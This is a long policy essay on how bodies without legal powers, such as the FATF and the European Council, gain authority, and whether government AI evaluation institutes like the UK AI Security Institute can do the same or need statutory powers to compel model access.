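# How coordination bodies gain authority without legal power, and whether AI evaluators can do the same

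## What coordination bodies are, and what it means to have authority without legal power

A coordination body is a standing forum where several governments or regulators agree on common positions, but it has no power to bind its members or anyone else. One example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the international standards against money laundering. It has only 39 members, 37 of them countries, but it monitors the rules of most countries in the world, according to *Shades of (in)formality* (Rodriguez Toribio, 2022), a doctoral thesis on how FATF's design changed over three decades. It also keeps a blacklist that does economic damage to the countries on it. The G7 and the G20 are looser and more political coordination bodies.

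Coordination bodies lack legal competence, the power, given by a law or treaty, to make decisions that bind others. The EU's Council of ministers has it, since together with the European Parliament it passes laws that apply across the Union. A lawyer can check whether a body has competence by reading the relevant law or treaty. Under Article 13 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), for instance, each EU institution may act only within the powers that the treaties confer on it, so it has a power only if an article confers it.

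A body without competence can still produce soft law, meaning written standards, codes or recommendations that nobody has a legal duty to follow. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began that way in 1948. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, point out that such texts can carry penalties outside the law, and that states sometimes use them to try out a commitment before they put it in a treaty. (Their own definition is wider and takes in insurers' conditions and the ethics rules of scientific publishing.)

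### De facto and legitimate authority

When political philosophers ask whether anyone has authority, most now use the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between de facto authority, which is descriptive, and legitimate authority, which depends on justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey its rules because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to rule. It has legitimate authority when it really does have that right. A junta that firmly controls the capital may have de facto authority without legitimate authority.

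Raz's own theory concerns legitimacy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. Current debate tends to center on Raz's answer, the "service conception", according to *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2015). Roughly, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working out each case themselves. A small country with no toxicology laboratory, for example, probably protects its consumers better by adopting an expert committee's limit on a pesticide than by guessing. This test doesn't depend on legal powers, so a body with none could be legitimate within its field and a ministry with extensive powers could fail.

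Philosophers separate theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something (a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authority, which gives them a reason to do something. On Raz's view, a practical authority's directive replaces many of the reasons for and against an action, so the person who obeys has to that extent handed over the judgment. For bodies that only advise, this gives a way to tell authority from good advice. A company takes advice if it repeats a tester's tests and agrees with the result, but it treats the tester as an authority if it repairs a flaw simply because the tester reported one.

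A coordination body has de facto authority when others regularly follow its judgment although it has no legal right to command them. This sense is weaker than Raz's, which does not fit these bodies exactly. Raz holds that all legal authorities, even those that are merely de facto, claim to be legitimate, a thesis that Spector (2019) examines in *A Pragmatic Reconstruction of Law's Claim to Authority*. Coordination bodies usually make no such claim and call their output recommendations. Others may follow a body out of trust, convenience or fear, without believing it has any right to rule, and much of the disagreement about these bodies is over which of those reasons explains their authority.

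### A five-step scale

"Regularly follow" can mean anything from a minister reading a memo to a parliament rewriting its banking law. This report introduces the scale below, which divides that range into five steps. No published source uses the scale, and placing a body on it takes some judgment.

| Step | What would place a body there | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consulted | Those who hold the power to decide ask for the body's view first, and feel free to decide otherwise | The body publishes views that nobody requested |
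| 2. Followed by default | Governments or firms adopt its position without reopening the argument, and those who depart from it explain why | They do what they had already planned to do |
| 3. Costly to ignore | Someone departs from its position and loses something identifiable, such as credit, customers or a negotiation | It criticises them in public and nothing changes for them |
| 4. Written into others' binding rules | A law, regulation or licence names its document or copies the content, so that breaking the standard breaks the law | A law mentions the body with approval |
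| 5. Given legal powers of its own | A law or treaty lets the body, or its successor, take decisions that bind others | A law or treaty records that the body exists |

The second step is the hardest to establish. A government's conduct may match a recommendation without being caused by it, so the useful cases are those in which the government had earlier wanted something else. Establishing the third step requires finding the loss. For example, a national head of delegation told Rodriguez Toribio in an interview that, within days, a country on the FATF's blacklist loses half its correspondent banking relationships, the links through which banks make payments abroad. This is one insider's figure, but it shows that the loss comes from the decisions of private banks, since the FATF itself does not impose fines. The fourth and fifth steps leave a legal text that anyone can read.

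A body can be on several steps at once, and on different steps for different audiences. The United States may treat a recommendation as one opinion among many, while a small economy does not dare ignore it. A body can also climb the steps out of order or fall back to a lower one.

### The European Council, from fireside chat to institution

The European Council, the regular meeting of the EU's national leaders, has been on every step of the scale. (It is a different body from the Council of ministers, which makes law.) The summits that preceded it barely reached the first step, because the leaders did not keep even their own commitment to meet. The leaders of the six original member states met in Paris in February 1961, and that July in Bonn they announced that they would meet at regular intervals. Quarrels over political union and British entry and a French boycott followed, and the leaders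 did not meet again until May 1967 (General Secretariat of the Council, *The European Council*, 2012).

In December 1974 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, hosted a summit in Paris at which European Community leaders agreed to meet three times a year and whenever necessary. The agreement deliberately had no treaty basis. According to *The European Council* (de Schoutheete and Wallace, 2002), the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments feared that a leaders' club would dominate the Community's institutions, and thought that denying it a legal basis would contain it. Others preferred informality for their own reasons, including the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who wanted "no papers, no officials".

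The containment did not work. In 1979 the leaders launched the European Monetary System, which tied member states' exchange rates together. The text that launched it was exactly 63 words long, according to *European Council Conclusions* (Cloos, 2022), by a former chief of staff to the Commission's president. At Fontainebleau in June 1984 the leaders broke a budget deadlock after years of acrimony. By then the European Council had reached at least the second step, with ministers and officials taking the leaders' line as their starting point.

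The Milan summit of June 1985 is an example of the third. The leaders proposed a conference to revise the treaties, and Denmark, Greece and the United Kingdom objected. They lost because, as Cloos explains, existing law treated calling such a conference as a procedural decision, which needed only a simple majority in the Council of Ministers. Eight months later all three signed the treaty that the conference produced. In January 1985 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, had told Parliament that the European Council was "not set up as such by the Treaty of Rome", but that it acted as the Council of Ministers on Community business (Hansard, 1985). So the leaders had no powers as a summit, but they could use the ministers' powers when they needed them.

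Around the same time, the Community institutions began routinely enacting the leaders' political bargains, which were often detailed, into law. *The European Council and the Community Method* (de Schoutheete, 2012), by a former Belgian ambassador to the EU, gives the multi-year budget deals of the Delors era as examples. This is the fourth step in substance, though the laws copied the content of the bargains and did not need to cite them.

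The European Council gained formal recognition gradually. Article 2 of the Single European Act, in force from July 1987, is three sentences long in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Single European Act* (1988). It lists who attends and requires at least two meetings a year. It gives the European Council no power to decide anything, so the body's position on the scale did not change. The Maastricht Treaty of 1993 gave it the task of setting general political guidelines, and the Amsterdam Treaty of 1999 let it decide on common strategies in foreign policy, a first, limited example of the fifth step. The distinction between a summit and a body with legal power to decide still mattered. When the leaders met in May 1998 to decide on the adoption of the euro, they had to meet as the Council rather than as the European Council, under the Council's rules of procedure. De Schoutheete and Wallace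 note that the result does not appear on the official list of European Council conclusions.

The Lisbon Treaty made the European Council a full EU institution on 1 December 2009. It now elects its own president, proposes the head of the Commission to Parliament and appoints the Union's foreign-policy chief. Its binding acts need a legal basis in the treaty, and anyone entitled to sue can challenge them before the Court of Justice. Article 15 also provides that it "shall not exercise legislative functions". The conclusions it issues after each summit still have no binding force. De Schoutheete observes that the leaders' practice went well beyond the treaty's wording both before and after Lisbon. After thirty-five years of formalisation (the change by which an informal body, or its successor, receives legal powers), most of the European Council's influence still does not rest on legal powers.

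This precedent is about as favourable as any, because the participants were the political superiors of the ministers who held the legal powers, and could direct their own governments to carry out what they had agreed. A laboratory of scientists who test other people's software has no one it can direct in this way.

### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The safety evaluations discussed here look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and for weak safeguards. Evaluators choose a harm, break it into the tasks that someone trying to cause it would have to complete, and have the model try them, usually many times and with software tools. They then compare the results with a baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine or what an expert can do alone.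 To test safeguards, they act as attackers and try to get the model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

A high score is firm evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the evaluators may not have found the right instructions or tools in the time they had. How informative their results are therefore depends on how much access they get and for how long.

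Pre-deployment testing is the same work done on a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives evaluators access to a late version, which they test for some days or weeks. They report what they found, and the developer decides whether to fix the problems, delay the release or go ahead. Where no law requires any of this, the developer also decides whether testing happens at all, which version the evaluators see and how much they may publish. In the terms above, the evaluators act as a theoretical authority. Their report can give the developer a reason to believe that the model is dangerous, but the developer decides whether to treat that as a reason to hold the model back.

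The UK and US governments announced the first public institutes for this work in November 2023. The British one, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside a government department, and it depends on developers' willingness to give it access to their models. The American one has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its greatest difficulty has been with its own government. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, groups these two with Japan's institute and gives the absence of regulatory powers as one of their defining features. It lists similar bodies in places including Canada, France and Singapore, and reports critics' concern that closeness to industry could make the institutes less impartial. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission,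 does have legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models, under the EU's AI Act. None of these is strictly a coordination body, because each belongs to a single government or to the EU, but most of them, like the FATF and the European Council of 1975, cannot compel anyone.

People disagree about whether an AI evaluation body can gain that kind of reach without a statute. Some think it can, because developers and governments will get into the habit of relying on judgments that save them work and help them avoid mistakes. Others think such a body's authority always comes from a state, a market or a pending law that can punish those who ignore it. Some people also object to the ambition itself, arguing that a body that steers others without legal power escapes the courts and parliaments that keep legal power in check.

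## The view that authority grows from being useful

Some political scientists and lawyers think that a body without legal powers earns authority by doing work that others cannot easily do. Governments and firms first ask for its opinion because it knows something they don't. They come to rely on it because checking everything again would take a lot of work, and eventually so many of them rely on it that leaving would be even harder. This view explains the lower steps of the scale well, up to the point where a body is hard to ignore. Its more ambitious supporters think it also explains why legislatures sometimes give such bodies legal powers.

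The parts of this argument come from research on expert communities, networks of regulators, peer review and the reputations of government agencies, but no single author has set out the whole.

### From scarce knowledge to common practice

On this view, authority starts to grow when officials do not understand a problem. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert communities, Haas (1992) asked how governments decide what they want in that situation. A government that did not know whether industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer could not tell from its trade figures what to seek in a treaty. The scientists who explained the physical process helped to shape what it saw as its interests. Haas calls such a group an epistemic community: professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of proof and a policy goal.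 Officials consult them, then delegate to them, and some join ministries and international secretariats. Haas argues that the cooperation they establish there can last even after the states that could once have compelled it lose their dominance.

The experts' method then becomes the common reference point. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, argues that officials have too much information and too many consultants, and that a code of practice from a global body of fellow regulators offers them "a kind of safe harbor", because they can adopt it and defend the choice to their superiors. The World Bank, for example, wrote procurement guidelines for its own use. Its staff later drew on that experience in advising the UN's trade-law commission on a model procurement law, which more than 20 countries used in drafting their own laws. The example only partly supports this view, though, because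 the Bank also put its guidelines into every loan agreement, so many governments first met them as a condition of getting money.

Next, officials carry the agreed text home. Slaughter (1997) described the state as "unbundling" into courts, agencies and legislatures that each deal directly with their counterparts abroad. Nobody in such a network can give orders, so members have to persuade one another. At home, however, the same officials can write regulations, issue fines and refuse licences, so a text with no legal force can gain the backing of national law without a treaty.

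Slaughter summarises a study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, which found that rules tend to spread from stronger states to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trains hundreds of foreign regulators and signs cooperation agreements with their agencies. When a foreign agency lacks the legal powers to cooperate on the SEC's terms, the SEC generally asks it to get them from its legislature. Foreign agencies flooded the Americans with requests for help, which supports the idea that usefulness drives the process. But the SEC also had its own reason to help, since compatible regulators abroad extend its reach. Slaughter concedes that nobody had good evidence of how far national rules had converged, or how much of that convergence networks had caused.

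Peer review deals with those who depart from the common position. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, find a pattern across EU policy, from drug authorisation to water quality. Member states and EU institutions jointly set broad goals and ways of measuring progress. National authorities pursue the goals as they see fit, but must report their results and defend them before their counterparts from other countries. The participants then revise the goals based on what they learned. Regulators who do the same work in another country will probably see through a technical excuse that a minister could use on a journalist. Sometimes the departure is an improvement, and the standard changes. This corresponds to the second step of the scale.

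Sabel and Zeitlin admit that peer review can fail when nothing else supports it. Governments may ignore the recommendations without penalty, take part only as a formality, or submit data that makes them look good.

### A shared test, with invented figures

Finally, each adoption makes it harder for the next party to differ. Raustiala borrows the economic idea of network effects, in which a telephone becomes more valuable to its owner as more people get one. An example with invented figures shows how this could work for tests of AI models.

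Suppose five countries each require a developer to pass a national test that costs the developer 10. The countries' evaluators then design a shared test, which costs 14 because it has to cover everything any of the five wants to know. A country that accepts the shared test drops its own.

| Countries accepting the shared test | Cost of the shared test | Cost of the remaining national tests | Developer's total |
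|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| 2 | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

If only one country accepts the shared test, the developer pays 4 more than before and has no reason to take it. If two accept it, the developer saves 6, and each further acceptance saves another 10. The difficulty is therefore at the start, and there are simple ways around it. Two governments can commit at the same time, which a standing forum makes much easier to arrange, or one government can pay the extra 4.

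A country that holds out still adds only 10 to the developer's costs, but its position gets worse even though nobody has ordered it to do anything. Its test grows from one fifth of the developer's bill to more than two fifths once the other four countries have accepted the shared test. The developer can then direct all its lobbying at one ministry, and it might release its models in that country last.

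The same arithmetic can keep a mediocre test in use. Once all five countries accept the shared test, the developer's bill would double if one country also required a better test that costs the same 14. A standard gets adopted because it is useful, but it may stay in place because switching is expensive.

### How a reputation can lead to legal powers

The theories above explain why others follow a body, but they explain less about how it gains powers of its own. The best evidence on the second question comes from American history. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, studied why some federal agencies before 1928 got the policies they wanted over the objections of powerful politicians while others did not.

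Harvey Wiley, who ran the Chemistry Bureau of the US Department of Agriculture, campaigned for twenty years for a national law on food and drugs. Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s. Wiley and his staff sent members large amounts of data from their studies, lectured around the country and built a coalition of more than a hundred organisations, including doctors, farmers, temperance campaigners and women's clubs. The Pure Food and Drugs Act passed in 1906 and created the authority that the Food and Drug Administration's work rests on. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the Agriculture Department's chief forester, won control of the national forest reserves from the Interior Department, even though the Speaker of the House had denounced his bureau as a fraud in 1903.

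The Interior Department controlled vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in pensions, but these legal powers did not give it influence. Carpenter calls it perhaps the feeblest agency in the government of its day. He argues that successful agencies had a reputation for doing something nobody else could do, and supporters so varied that no party could dismiss them as a faction. The reputation had to rest on real ability. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's later history of the Food and Drug Administration, treats the agency's reputation as the main source of its power and also as one of the limits on it.

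Wiley's bureau, a government laboratory, is a closer precedent for an AI evaluation body than a summit of national leaders is. But it gained authority mainly because allies pressed Congress to act, and hardly at all because food manufacturers came to trust its chemists. An international body has no parliament that could give it powers in the same way.

### The case for AI evaluators

The argument fits AI well in at least one respect, because officials know little about it and few people can help them. Wallach and colleagues wrote that policymakers were acting in an information vacuum or relying on research by the companies that sell the systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models. The UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so one government laboratory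 employs a sizeable share of these specialists.

AI evaluation also lacks a common reference point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares laws, bills and strategies in places such as Canada, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore. Thirty of the provisions it covers make a national authority responsible for evaluation. The jurisdictions agree on requiring tests, but in most cases do not address what counts as passing. If an evaluator developed a workable answer, other countries could copy it, much as they copied the model procurement law.

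Several recent authors want the institutes to supply that answer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on models that developers let anyone download, describes safety institutes as "uniquely positioned" to lead on risk thresholds and test methods. It argues that the institutes' international network should agree common standards because people can run such models in any country. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that developers want to avoid repeated tests that differ from country to country, so a best practice that the institutes agree on becomes the standard. Belfield expects the existing structures to create their own pressure to close loopholes and harmonise rules. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, suggests a similar path from a small club to global standards, but concedes that the FATF's blacklist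 has no easy equivalent in AI.

Developers may also accept evaluation for the sake of their reputation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers placing outside evaluators within AI companies, points out that developers can improve their reputation by submitting to credible scrutiny and showing how they fixed the weaknesses. It also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such clauses would make companies more willing to be assessed, but the public would learn less from a good result if companies could suppress bad ones.

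Belfield relies on restricting access to chips as well as on usefulness. The paper proposes that governments deny large quantities of advanced chips to developers who refuse oversight, and that countries without certified regulation be unable to import them.

Carpenter's point about uniqueness raises a further difficulty for government institutes. Private evaluators are already specialising. Apollo Research tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, and in December 2025 evaluation organisations got a forum for agreeing shared standards. If a developer can get an equally credible test from a non-profit, a government institute has less influence over that developer.

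The view can be tested. *Public and private authority in the transnational response* (2017), an article on the financial committees that coordinated after the 2008 crisis, proposes three signs that such arrangements have influence of their own. The arrangements should grow gradually and survive shifts in the balance of power. Their members should argue about shared purposes instead of threatening each other. And firms should sometimes resist a costly standard and lose. If AI evaluators have this kind of influence, cooperation should deepen with each round of testing and survive a change of government, and developers should act on findings even when doing so costs them money. If developers cooperate only when the results are convenient, the evaluators are useful but have little authority.

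### Coordination problems and conflicts of interest

Usefulness works best as a source of authority in coordination problems, where everyone mainly wants to do what everyone else does. Once a country has settled on driving on the left, for example, a driver who switches sides puts himself in danger, so the rule needs very little enforcement. The parties may disagree over which standard to choose, as when two governments each want their own test adopted. But if both would rather share either test than have two, their agreement will hold once they make it.

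In a conflict of interest, someone gains by departing from the standard while others keep to it. Suppose two governments now share a perfect test and must decide whether to hold back models that fail it. In this example, again with invented figures, each gets a benefit of 8 if both are strict and 5 if both are lenient. If only one is lenient, developers move there, so it gets 10 and the strict one gets 3. Each government does better by being lenient whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 3), so both end up with 5, though both would prefer 8. Improving the test would not help, because both already know what they are releasing. A penalty of more than 2 for leniency would change the outcome, but someone has to be able to impose it.

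Developers face the same choice. A company may be glad to learn from an evaluator that its model helps people make weapons, and still refuse to keep a profitable model off the market while its rivals sell theirs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the UK institute would have no recourse if a developer stopped cooperating. Conflicting financial interests may also explain why so many governments require tests without defining a pass. Agreeing how to measure a danger is mostly a coordination problem, but setting a limit on that danger determines who loses money.

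The view's main proponents knew about this limit. Haas accepts that the international distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and cites a study of the postwar economic settlement in which experts could agree only on matters away from high politics. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, warn that cooperation is hard to start when the parties have sharply different outlooks, or when one powerful player can veto what it dislikes. Networks are also common in fields where governments had already failed to agree on something stronger than a network. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* recounts that attempts at a global competition regime have failed since 1947, and that national regulators built informal networks without treaties. Slaughter writes that the United States preferred a network for antitrust because it disagreed with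 important trading partners and had much to lose in a formal negotiation.

Supporters have two replies. The first, from Haas, is that interests can change. A lenient government may stop valuing leniency at 10 if it learns that a model released on its territory could shut down its own hospitals. This is plausible for dangers that cross borders, and it gives evaluators a way to influence a conflict, but it doesn't change the position of a government that understands the risk and accepts it.

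Sabel and Zeitlin answer with the "penalty default", a fallback rule so unattractive that everyone would rather negotiate. Their main example is the Florence Forum, where the European Commission, national regulators and industry worked out rules for Europe's electricity market. When talks stalled, the Commission threatened to apply competition law, which could leave the obstructive parties worse off than a compromise would. Sabel and Zeitlin deny that this amounts to ordinary state power, because the Commission could not have written workable rules without the Forum. That is a good argument about where the rules came from, but the threat that kept the parties negotiating depended on legal powers that the Commission had and the Forum lacked.

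## The view that authority is borrowed from those who can compel

A second group of scholars would see nothing unusual in the Florence Forum. They think governments and companies that follow a body without legal powers are usually reacting to something else that can hurt them, such as a state, a market or a pending law. In their view, the body's authority lasts only as long as the threat from this "backing power" does.

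Usually, a state with a large market wants a particular rule, and a committee with no legal powers publishes that rule as a recommendation. Other governments adopt it to keep their access to the market. Companies adopt it for the same reason, or because they expect a harsher law if they refuse. If the state loses interest, the text stays the same, but fewer governments and companies follow it.

### Large markets and their rules

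Summarising the book *All Politics Is Global* for Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments that regulate large markets, at that time the United States and the European Union, make the rules that everyone else follows. Drezner considers agreement between the two necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Whether they agree depends largely on how much it would cost their own industries to change. Those costs are highest in trades that people cannot easily leave, such as farming, so Drezner expects few common rules there.

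Genetically modified food fits the prediction. The American and European governments wrote different rules and each promoted its own in friendly international forums. Neither persuaded the other, and other countries split between the two. After the financial crises of the 1990s, by contrast, both powers wanted stricter financial standards, which would be costly for developing countries. They worked through the Financial Stability Forum, a small club, because the larger financial institutions usually decided by consensus, which made it harder for them to get their way. On this account, a coordination body is a venue that powerful states choose and can replace when it no longer suits them.

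The hardest case for Drezner's argument is access to medicines. In 2001 campaigners including Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières won a declaration that loosened international patent rules for public health, apparently through persuasion rather than power. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms, and the exemption narrowed. This is only one case, but it is the essay's best evidence that a rule weakens without the backing of a large market.

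Some rules were never meant to have much effect. Raustiala, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), explains Drezner's term "sham standards" as rules so loose and ambiguous that they change nothing. A government can comply fully with a sham standard without changing what it does, so its compliance is not evidence that the body behind the standard has authority.

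Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, examines this mechanism more closely in financial regulation. The United States was dominant in finance because it would have lost more by changing its own preferred rule than by trying to change everyone else's. American regulators therefore wrote rules for domestic reasons, and other countries had to react. Some gained by copying the rule and needed no pressure, while others would have lost by copying it and chose something different. Regulators in the dominant financial centres had little reason to object unless that choice did harm there. When it did, they applied political pressure, and Simmons argues that governments create multilateral bodies in these conditions to increase that pressure. The FATF, with its blacklist, looks like a body of this kind.

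On this theory, governments turn to a coordination body when a standard's usefulness has not been enough to persuade others to adopt it. Simmons concludes that the dominant financial centres imposed the decisions behind most of the harmonisation of the 1980s and 1990s, and that negotiators were then "merely splitting hairs". The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank supervision, was 27 years old when Simmons's article appeared, and an American or a Briton had chaired it for 19 of those years. That fits the theory, but it also fits the view that authority comes from expertise, since Simmons notes that much of the world's regulatory expertise was in the same two countries.

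In *Even Giants*, a paper on securities and personal data first presented in 2004, Bach and Newman treat regulatory capacity as a source of influence alongside market size. Their effects are hard to separate in finance because the same countries had both. AI is a better test because the two are in different places.

### Companies that expect a law

The political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert similarly argue that European companies regulate themselves more readily when they expect legislation if they don't. This threat is known as the shadow of hierarchy.

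Some invented figures illustrate when such a threat works. Suppose cooperating with a voluntary tester costs a developer 2, and a law would cost it 20. The developer puts the chance of a law at 10% if it cooperates and 40% if it refuses. Refusing therefore adds an expected cost of 6, which is more than the cost of cooperating, so the developer cooperates. If ministers lose interest and refusing would raise the chance only from 0 to 5%, the added expected cost is 1 and the developer stops cooperating. It would also stop if it thought a law was 90% likely either way, because cooperating would then gain it nothing except perhaps some influence over the wording.

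The threat therefore has to be credible and depend on how companies behave. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made roughly this kind of threat in August 2026 when he told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if circumstances changed and a law might help, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* (2026). An unconditional promise of binding rules, like the one in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, gives developers less reason to cooperate in the meantime.

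Each developer also depends on its rivals, since a law provoked by one developer's refusal would apply to all of them. The incentive to cooperate is probably strongest when there are few companies and each one's conduct affects what the government does. Belfield estimates that five to ten companies matter in frontier AI.

### What moves AI developers

Developers might have several reasons to open their models to an evaluator that cannot compel them. These reasons would all look the same while everyone is cooperating, but the differences should appear when circumstances change.

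| Reason for cooperating | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected legislation | Access narrows when ministers drop the idea of a law | Access stays the same after they drop it |
| Government contracts | Companies that sell to a government give its evaluators more than other companies do | Companies with no public contracts cooperate just as fully |
| Export controls | Companies put the wishes of the state that controls their exports or their chips ahead of a foreign evaluator's | A company gives a foreign evaluator access against that state's wishes |
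| Reputation | Companies publicise the tests, and cooperate more after a scandal | Companies submit models for tests that will stay secret |
| Useful findings | Companies hand over models early enough to fix what the testers find | Companies hand over models too late to change them |

The AI Security Institute favours the last explanation, saying that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. The institute has an interest in saying so, but there is some support for the claim. One of its teams recently broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express. The team's leader said that companies try to fix the problems the testers find and report back.

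Events later that year gave a better test. In April Anthropic had let the UK AISI examine Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking abilities, and no other government body outside the United States got access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not provide the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The clearest change between April and September was in what the American government wanted, since there is no sign that the British testers had become less useful, and the threat of a British law had, if anything, grown.

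Anthropic's stated reason was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so the case is not conclusive. But the White House did not have to rely on goodwill alone when it made its request. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

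*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The return is harder to explain by borrowed power. American permission allowed the companies to resume, but Britain had passed no law in the meantime that obliged them to. Something on the British side still made cooperation worthwhile, perhaps useful findings, reputation or the prospect of a law.

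The episode also separates the two influences that Bach and Newman describe. Britain has more testing capacity, since the UK AISI's budget is several times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year. But when access to unreleased models became a conflict between the two governments, the United States, which has the larger market and is home to the companies, decided who saw them. Britain's capacity has won it influence on a coordination problem, the sharing of testing tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the UK AISI's free testing software.

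Chips could give some states even more leverage. Belfield observes that each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Belfield's plan to withhold chips from uncooperative developers relies on that concentration. He concedes that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms reduced the computing power that developers need. The plan would also give most of the leverage to the states that control the chips, regardless of who ran the tests.

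### The case for a regulator that can compel

If authority is borrowed, an evaluator can lose it overnight because of someone else's decision. As a remedy, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, proposed a dedicated UK regulator on 13 July 2026, two months before the White House made its request. The regulator would have powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when harms come to light. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group credits the UK AISI with world-class technical ability but argues that the AISI relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

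The group had been examining the voluntary system since its early months. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised access to their models before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. By 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried by reports that the UK institute could not access some of the models.

The proposed powers solve different problems. Compulsory access would give testers information, but a developer that already knows its model is dangerous could still release it. Release conditions address that, and if every company selling in Britain has to meet the same conditions, none of them loses British customers to a less careful rival. Governments would still compete with each other, though. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to be strict, the one that was strict alone did worst.

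Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since come to a similar view. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to stop a deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety. Whether the institute has authority or only gives good advice depends mainly on what happens in such a disagreement, and under the present arrangement the company gets its way.

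Supporters of compulsion differ over who should hold the powers. The campaign group ControlAI would turn the UK AISI itself into the regulator.

### What compulsion could cost

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper drawing on people from industry, academia and civil society, argues against this view. It recommends a statute that would make the UK AISI independent but give it no regulatory powers, because developers trust it as a technical body and would stop trusting it if it could punish them. Its models are the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data while a separate office enforces the law, and technical bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

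These comparisons show that a technical body can earn respect without enforcement powers, but not that it would lose that respect by gaining them. The US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medicine off the market, built much of its power on a scientific reputation. A separate regulator would only partly meet the objection, because if a bad test result can lead to a ban, a developer's lawyers will be careful with the testers whichever agency issues the ban.

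Compulsion might also narrow what testers see. A statute has to define what a developer must provide, including which models, at what stage and for how long. A company that now volunteers an early version or an engineer's time might then provide only what the law requires. Parliament could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving the details to experts, as the Tony Blair Institute recommends for model access.

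The EU offers an early comparison. In August 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), its AI Office used new enforcement powers to request documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on how they test for cybersecurity risks and respond to incidents. Such documents are less informative than attacking the model itself, but one round of requests cannot show how the AI Office will use its powers over time.

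The worry that legal power would slow evaluators down is better founded. Simmons argues that non-binding agreements are preferred in finance partly because binding ones take so long that the market changes in the meantime. The UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A regulator that had to give notice, hear objections and defend its decisions in court would probably struggle to match that speed, at least for decisions on release.

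The fear that compulsion would deter recruits has the least evidence behind it. Many of the UK AISI's technical staff took pay cuts to join, and many want more government intervention in AI, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. People with those views seem unlikely to leave because their findings gained legal force.

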